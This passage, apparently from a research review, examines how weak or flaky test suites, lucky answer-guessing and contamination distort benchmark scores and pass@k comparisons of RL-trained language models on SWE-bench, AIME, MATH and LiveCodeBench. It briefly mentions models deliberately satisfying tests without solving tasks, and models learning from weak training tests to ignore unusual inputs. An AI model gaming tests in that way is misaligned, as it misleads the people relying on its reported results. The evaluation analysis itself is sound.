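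Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which would inflate the scores by just over six percentage points. Multiplying 29.6% by 28.6% gives only 8.5%, so the 11% presumably also includes patches that failed the developers' full tests. The estimate may still be too low, because they counted a patch as wrong only when they were certain.

#### Stronger tests for the leading agents

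*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and repaired the program that reads the test results. It found 176 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Lite and 169 in SWE-bench Verified. These counts include both patches that passed because the tests were too weak and patches that the program wrongly recorded as passing. Correcting both problems changed the positions of 18 of the 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on the Verified leaderboard.

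A later audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found many more patches that passed the original tests but failed stronger ones. It retested 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

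The method has two stages. In the first, a language model writes tests for code that the developers' fix affects but the existing tests don't run. In the second, a language model writes deliberately faulty versions of the fix, and three models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the original. If a faulty version passes the tests, the system writes a test to catch it. If a version with the same behaviour fails, the system loosens the test that rejected it, since that test would also reject correct patches by other authors.

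The method strengthened the suites for 50.2% of the tasks, while Yu and colleagues report 2% for *UTBoost*. The difference shows how much an audit's result depends on how thorough its tests are. A low count of wrong patches may mean that the programs are good or that the new tests are weak.

Their main example also shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as wrong. A task in Django, a web framework, asks for a change to how Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix first converts the password to text, in case someone has entered it as a number. Twenty-five accepted patches omit this conversion and fail when the password is a number. This is a real fault because the receiving function requires text, but passwords are usually text already, so a maintainer might consider the omission minor.

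The 19.8% from *SWE-ABS* and the 11% from Wang and colleagues measure different quantities. Yu and colleagues count every patch that fails their tests, while Wang and colleagues relied on human judgement for patches that passed the developers' tests. The two audits also examined different agents. Both still find that a substantial share of accepted patches is wrong, whereas Yue and colleagues dismissed guesswork in code as nearly impossible.

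These newer results give only limited support to the claim that weaker models have more false accepts. *SWE-ABS* rejects between 15.5% and 21.1% of the accepted patches from each of the four best agents, and the agent with the highest original score has the highest share rejected. But the four original scores are within two percentage points of each other, so this comparison can't test a relationship that Stroebl and colleagues found across a much wider range of ability.

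Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where agents need to change more code and the best one solved only 45.9%. They could strengthen about the same share of test suites as on SWE-bench Verified. Even when agents score low on a difficult benchmark, some of the solutions that pass may be wrong.

All of these audits concern unintended errors, whereas deliberately satisfying the tests without solving the task is a different failure from luck.

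### Tests that change their verdict

A flaky test can give different results when run twice on the same program. Brown and colleagues raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's score on SWE-bench Lite from 15.9% to 56% with 250 attempts, but they also found flaky tests in 34 of the benchmark's 300 problems (11.3%). In 30 of those 34, the test results varied even for the developers' own fix.

Flaky tests can cause a correct patch to fail or a wrong one to pass. Repeated sampling makes wrong patches that pass more likely to affect the score. If each wrong patch has a 10% chance of passing on any run, at least one of 250 wrong patches will almost certainly pass if each is run once.

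Brown and colleagues reduced this risk by running the tests 11 times for each patch on these problems and taking the majority verdict. A wrong patch that passes 10% of runs then has about a 0.03% chance of being accepted, and there is a 7% chance that at least one of 250 such patches is accepted. But a wrong patch that passes 30% of runs is accepted about 8% of the time, so at least one of 250 would almost certainly be accepted.

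But flakiness can't explain most of the gain. A score of 56% means 168 problems solved. Even if the model had solved all 34 flaky problems by luck, 134 would remain, or 44.7%, almost three times the score with one attempt. Brown and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the flaky problems and found a similar trend.

Stable but incomplete tests are a larger concern. Brown and colleagues scored patches with the benchmark's ordinary tests, which accept some wrong patches even when they give the same result on every run. We can't simply subtract the later audits' 11% or 20% from the reported score, because those audits mostly covered stronger agents and counted individual patches. With 250 attempts, a problem loses credit only if every accepted patch is wrong. This is most likely when the model has only one or two accepted patches, and those are the problems that extra attempts add to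 the solved total.

### Correct programs that fail

A test suite can also reject correct programs. CodeContests includes supposedly correct solutions to its problems, and Brown and colleagues ran these solutions on the tests. Of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, 35 (29%) had at least one such solution that failed.

They identified two causes. Some problems have several correct outputs, but the suite accepts only the stored one. If a problem asks for any route between two cities, for example, a program that prints a different valid route fails. Other tests use inputs that the problem rules out, such as zero where the description specifies a positive number. Correct programs may handle such an input differently because the problem doesn't define what they should do with it.

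The second cause is that the altered tests, which made CodeContests much stricter, can contain invalid inputs. The AlphaCode team checked that 30 correct solutions agreed on these tests, but another correct program can still handle an invalid input differently.

More recent work uses two programs to avoid these errors. *CodeContests+* (2025) describes a validator, which checks that each input follows the rules of the problem. A special judge, also called a checker, decides whether to accept an output, even if it differs from the stored one. *CodeHacker* (2026) evaluates test suites on 2,000 problems from this collection, half of which need a special judge. It reports separately how often a suite accepts correct programs and how often it rejects wrong ones. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between these rates, since a suite that rejects every program never accepts a wrong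 one.

More attempts can make up for false rejects, as long as the suite accepts some correct programs, but they also give false accepts more chances to occur. Suppose a model writes a correct program on 1% of attempts, and the suite accepts only one correct program in ten. The false rejects lower the chance of success within 100 attempts from 63% to 10%, but within 10,000 attempts it is almost 100% either way. The two errors therefore don't cancel out, even if they are equally common at one attempt.

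Strengthened suites can have the same problem. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 tasks in MBPP+ on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on very large numbers. They excluded these tasks to avoid counting correct programs as false accepts of the original suite.

Faulty reference solutions can produce the same confusion. Liu and colleagues found errors in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions and rewrote them before generating expected outputs. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, had a misplaced condition and rejected the 31st of every month. If the extended tests had used its output for 31 December 1999, they would have failed every program that correctly accepted the date.

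In SWE-bench, a common cause of false rejects is a test that requires something the bug report doesn't mention, such as the exact wording of an error message. Wang and colleagues describe how OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by hiring 93 developers to find tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the reported bug. This removed many tasks that would have failed correct patches but didn't add tests to catch wrong ones, so SWE-bench Verified still accepted thousands of patches that later audits rejected.

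## Comparing the same models on mathematics and code

Another way to look for luck, which doesn't require anyone to judge a model's reasoning, is to compare its scores on numeric problems and on coding problems with test suites. Suppose a model can't solve any of the problems in either subject, but it guesses the correct number once in 1,000 attempts and writes a wrong program that passes the tests once in 100,000. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it would score 64% in mathematics and 1% in code. If a model's high pass@k in mathematics is mostly luck, its score should fall to nearly zero on coding problems with test suites.

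A model that scores near zero on code may still be good at mathematics. It may be unable to program, or the coding problems may be harder. A clear rise on code as samples increase is easier to interpret, because lucky passes can explain only a small part of it when the tests are good.

### Pythia and Gemma

Brown and colleagues ran eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on MATH and CodeContests. On MATH, Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, none of the models solved any problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

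Luck would produce this contrast, but sampling can also find rare working programs. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests over the same range of attempts. That is a more than 300-fold increase, compared with about 210-fold for Pythia-160M on MATH, so a steep rise alone is not a sign of luck. The two Gemma figures imply that about 0.3% of its attempts passed on the problems it solved. Most of these programs are probably correct, since the AlphaCode team found only 2 wrong programs among 50 that passed the final CodeContests tests.

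Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models failed because they were trained on less code than Llama and Gemma. A model that is weak at Python can't turn a correct approach into a working program. One syntax error fails the whole attempt, whereas a MATH solution full of errors can still end in the right number.

The problems also differ in difficulty. MATH includes middle-school exercises, while CodeContests has programming-contest problems. Brown and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models using the same total computation, which allows the smaller model many more attempts. The 8-billion-parameter model always had higher coverage on MATH, but the 70-billion-parameter model was almost always better on CodeContests. The smaller model's advantage on MATH need not come from lucky guesses, since it also did better on miniF2F, where guessing the answer gets no credit. Its weakness on CodeContests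 probably reflects how hard those problems are.

Pythia's zeros on code are therefore weak evidence that its MATH answers were lucky. Yona and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since nine of the ten chains they read were invalid. A fairer comparison of mathematics and code would take a model trained on plenty of code and give it programming tasks about as hard for it as the mathematics.

### Curves that cross in both subjects

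Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, in both mathematics and code. The subjects' difference in difficulty matters less here, because the question is whether the gap between two versions of a model changes in the same way in both subjects.

The mathematics experiments compared pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. Both versions were given the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The RL-trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts.

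The point where two curves cross can depend on very few problems. Yue and colleagues report that the base model eventually overtook DAPO-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024, although the trained model started nearly 30 points ahead. In the counts that Wen and colleagues published for the same two models, the trained model was still one problem ahead after 1,024 attempts. Because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, the model that leads after many attempts may change from one sampling run to the next.

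For code, Yue and colleagues tested Coder-R1, which another team had trained for 832 steps on about 12,000 programming problems. They compared it with its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench v5, a set of 279 contest problems from August 2024 to January 2025. They also compared DeepCoder-14B with its starting model on LiveCodeBench. Much as in mathematics, the trained models were ahead at small k, and their starting models caught up at large k.

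If lucky numeric guesses were the only reason base models catch up in mathematics, they should not also catch up on coding tasks graded by test suites, but they do. The curves can therefore cross without luck. Luck may still contribute in mathematics, because curves with the same shape can have different causes.

The coding experiments also used different starting models. The base models in mathematics had only been pretrained, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M had been trained to follow instructions and DeepCoder's starting model had been trained on reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1. The mathematics and coding results therefore come from related models rather than the same ones. A model that has only been pretrained may guess more, or spread its guesses more widely, than either starting model used for code.

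Yue and colleagues tested whether the crossing occurs because training makes a model's attempts more alike. They raised the trained model's temperature, from 0.6 to 0.9 on AMC23, until its output was about as random, token by token, as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the gap. The models could still differ in guessing, because two models can be equally random in their wording while one gives a much wider range of final answers.

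### Which problems each model solved

Yue and colleagues also listed which AIME 2024 problems one pair of models solved, and which ones another pair solved in a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Problems solved | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench range |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 23 | 23 |
| After RL | 19 | 20 |
| By both models | 19 | 19 |
| Only before RL | 4 | 4 |
| Only after RL | 0 | 1 |

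Someone guessing evenly among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would solve about 19 of the 30 problems on average, given 1,024 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts for their AIME curves, and presumably for this list too. The trained model solved 19 problems and the base model solved 23, a total the guesser would match or beat about one time in ten.

The total doesn't show whether the models were guessing, because it counts a problem solved once the same as one solved 900 times. A model that guessed evenly would get about one correct answer per problem, so checking for guessing requires the counts for each problem.

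All 19 problems on the trained model's AIME list are also on the base model's list. If both models had guessed evenly and independently, about 15 would be on both lists, and all 19 would be on both only about once in 6,200 cases. Some problems must have been easier than others for both models. This could be because of their mathematical difficulty, but it could also be because of their answers, since a model and its trained version probably favour many of the same numbers.

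The LiveCodeBench lists overlap almost as closely, although guessing a favourite number is little help on coding tasks. Such an overlap can therefore arise simply because both models find the same problems hard. The lists are less convincing as evidence that training makes models unable to solve problems they could solve before. If each problem solved by only one model were equally likely to be solved by either, the base model would solve all four of those AIME problems one time in 16, and the starting model would solve at least four of the five coding problems about one time in five.

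Only the trained model solved problem 430 in the LiveCodeBench range, so training may have enabled it to solve a problem that the starting model can't. But the starting model may have missed it by chance. Repeating the sampling would show whether each model consistently solves the problems that the other missed.

### Whether the base model could have written the solution

Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim than that the base model solves the same problems. They argue that the trained model's reasoning was already among the texts the base model could produce. To test this, they measured perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a model. For a response of T tokens, it is

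exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token))

where P is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. A lower value means that the model finds the text more predictable. They took two AIME 2024 problems at random and generated 16 responses to each with the base model and 16 with the trained one. The base model found the trained model's responses about as predictable as the more predictable of its own.

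This test doesn't depend on whether any answer is right, so lucky answers can't distort it. But perplexity averages over the whole response, so a single decisive step can have little effect on it. If a 1,000-token response contains one token with a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The base model could assign high probability to nearly all of the text and still almost never take the step that solves the problem. Two problems are also a small sample for a claim about everything a model can do.

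### A gain that lasts at large k

The best evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion also comes from code. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with reinforcement learning, first on about 49,000 mathematics problems and then on 8,520 programming problems. The smaller model started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The team tested it with 1,024 attempts at each problem in LiveCodeBench v6, which covers February to May 2025.

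Training raised the single-attempt score from 34.1% to 44.1%, and the trained model kept a lead of about 10 percentage points at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The starting model's chance of success per attempt was probably below 0.3% on any problem it failed 1,024 times. It might still solve some of these problems with far more attempts.

Wen and colleagues report that this persistent gap led Chen and colleagues to conclude that the base model "is likely guessing", presumably in mathematics, where base models do catch up. But when presenting the result, Chen and colleagues say only that they chose LiveCodeBench v6 because its correct answers are hard to guess. The stronger conclusion would require the same two models to converge in mathematics but not in code.

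Their mathematics results don't show this. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained models were also ahead, but the comparison stopped at 64 attempts. Guessing uniformly at random solves about 6% of AIME problems with 64 attempts and 64% with 1,024, so the comparison ended before such guessing could matter much. Even if the two curves had met at a larger k, luck would not be the only explanation, because two models that solve nearly every problem will have nearly equal scores whether or not either is guessing.

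Another of their results suggests that rewarding final answers teaches a model more than how to produce likely numbers. After training on mathematics alone, the smaller model's single-attempt score on LiveCodeBench v5 rose from 37.6% to 44.4%, and the larger model's from 53.1% to 58.9%. A habit of guessing numbers wouldn't help a model write programs that pass their tests. The gain might come from better reasoning or from more general habits, such as making better use of a long response.

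#### Why the coding results disagree

Lucky guesses don't easily explain why the results of Yue and colleagues differ from those of Chen and colleagues, since both used test suites. The amount and variety of training may matter more. Chen and colleagues trained on two subjects, while Coder-R1 was trained only on code. Wen and colleagues mention another team's suggestion that earlier experiments covered only one subject and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. That team found new patterns of reasoning after longer training, although it also acknowledged a loss at large k.

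The quality of the training tests may matter too. Chen and colleagues found wrong programs that passed every test in DeepCoder's training set but failed the official tests. When they added problems with weak tests to their own training data, the model's accuracy on new problems suddenly fell partway through training. They suspect it had learned to ignore unusual inputs or to write programs that were too slow. In Yue and colleagues' study, DeepCoder-14B was one of the two trained models whose starting models caught up on code. Rewarding lucky programs during training may therefore have contributed to that result, even if few lucky programs passed in the final evaluation, but nobody has tested this directly.

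### Rare successes and all-wrong groups

Two studies from 2026 try to prevent the loss at large k. Both start from a weakness in GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem if every attempt in the group fails. With groups of 8 and a success rate of 1%, this happens 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues had tried groups of 32 instead of 8, which raised pass@k slightly but not enough to match the base model.

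*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* calls the loss "pass@k inversion" and locates it in boundary problems, which it defines as those the base model solves in about 0.2% to 10% of attempts. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 on these problems by 39 percentage points on average.

The proposed remedy checks eight attempts by the base model at each training problem. If at least one is correct, GRPO runs as usual. Otherwise, the method discourages the model being trained from moving away from the base model on that problem. On olympiad problems, pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. Pass@1 also improved, from 25.1% under GRPO to 29.0%.

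The study doesn't test for guessing. Its theory assumes that correct attempts always earn the reward and incorrect ones never do, which sets the guess rate β to zero. Yet lucky guesses are hardest to tell from rare skill on boundary problems. If a model had no valid solution to a problem but a guess rate of 1%, the study would class it as a boundary problem. If training then stopped the guessing, the study would count the problem as lost. The remedy might therefore preserve useful rare solutions, lucky guesses or both.

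The pass@1 and pass@256 results for the base model and one of the three GRPO runs are identical, to the decimal, to those Yue and colleagues had already published for the same two benchmarks. These results are therefore not an independent replication. The tables also give an average of 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems overall, so the two figures can't be plain counts from the same set.

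Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to add solutions that the base model lacks. In each of three rounds, they sample up to 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of what the model can solve. They train it on 20 to 43 worked solutions, written by a teacher model, to problems near or beyond that limit, then use GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

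This doesn't contradict the claim that ordinary RLVR fails to extend the range of problems a model can solve, because the new method includes a teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning chains clearly outperformed its base model at every k. The two teams disagree less than it first appears, since both found little or no gain at large k from ordinary RLVR in mathematics and a gain when a teacher supplied new reasoning.

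Cai and colleagues likewise count final answers and describe no check for guessing. Guessing uniformly at random from the possible answers would solve 22.6% of AIME problems within 256 attempts. Four of the ten base-model AIME scores are below this level, as are three of the ten after curriculum training. Low scores don't prove that a model guessed, but luck could account for much of them. Larger gains, such as Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 26.7% to 45.6% on AIME 2025, are harder to attribute to luck, but a model could show the same rise by learning to narrow down the possible answers without finding valid solutions.

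Some of the base scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model Wen and colleagues used as a judge, got 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt per problem. Chen and colleagues list 55.5% and 92.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a slightly smaller model of the same type. The evaluation settings may have lowered the newer model's scores, for example by cutting off long responses. If so, part of the gain might come from learning to finish within the limit rather than from solving new kinds of problems.

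### Remembered answers

A model may also have seen a benchmark's problems and answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Remembered answers can look like lucky ones, but using new problems or switching between mathematics and code should affect the two differently.

| Source of success | Old numeric problems | New numeric problems | Old coding problems | New coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
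| Lucky guess | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Memory of the solution | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Valid reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that does well on old mathematics problems and badly on new coding problems could be guessing the mathematics answers or remembering them. New numeric problems help to separate the two, because a model can still guess their answers but can't recall them. This test is imperfect, since a new problem may closely resemble an old one.

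For Qwen2.5, the best available comparison is between the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Wen and colleagues note that AIME 2025 came out after the training cutoff of their base model, Qwen2.5-32B. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the model got the right answer to 26 of the 30 problems from 2024 and 23 of the 30 from 2025. Memorization can't explain the 23 correct answers from 2025, so high coverage on a contest doesn't require contamination. But lucky guesses on the 2025 problems could make up for the lack of remembered answers, which would hide any advantage that memorization gave the model in 2024.

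The judged solutions give more reason to suspect memorization. From 2024 to 2025, the number of problems with an accepted chain fell from 15 to 9 for the base model but stayed at 23 for the trained model. The base model may have memorized some of the 2024 solutions, or the 2025 problems may have been harder for it. But memorization can't account for most of the benefit of training, because training raised single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 from 3.6% to 36.0%.

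Results from smaller models show how unreliable it can be to compare two contests. In Cai and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14 problems from 2024 and 16 from 2025 within 256 attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 16 from 2024 and 6 from 2025. The contests may differ in difficulty and in how easy their answers are to guess, and each model made a limited number of attempts.

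MATH has been public for much longer, so the risk of contamination is greater. Qwen2.5-32B may have memorized some of the chains that the judge accepted on MATH-500 and AMC23, and Wen and colleagues say that this is hard to tell without knowing the training data. A valid chain doesn't rule out memorization, because a model can memorize a whole solution as well as a numeric answer.

Researchers can test for memorization without access to the training data. They can give the model the first half of a problem and check whether it reproduces the second half word for word, which would be strong evidence that the problem was in that data. They can also change the numbers in a problem and check whether the model still gives the original answer. Both tests can miss memorization, since a model may have memorized an answer without the exact wording of the problem, or may apply a memorized method to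 new numbers.

Contamination can affect code as well. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add new tests to old public problems, so a model can pass them with a remembered program. LiveCodeBench reduces this risk by using problems from recent contests, and Chen and colleagues removed training problems that overlapped with their benchmarks. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the lasting gain on LiveCodeBench v6.
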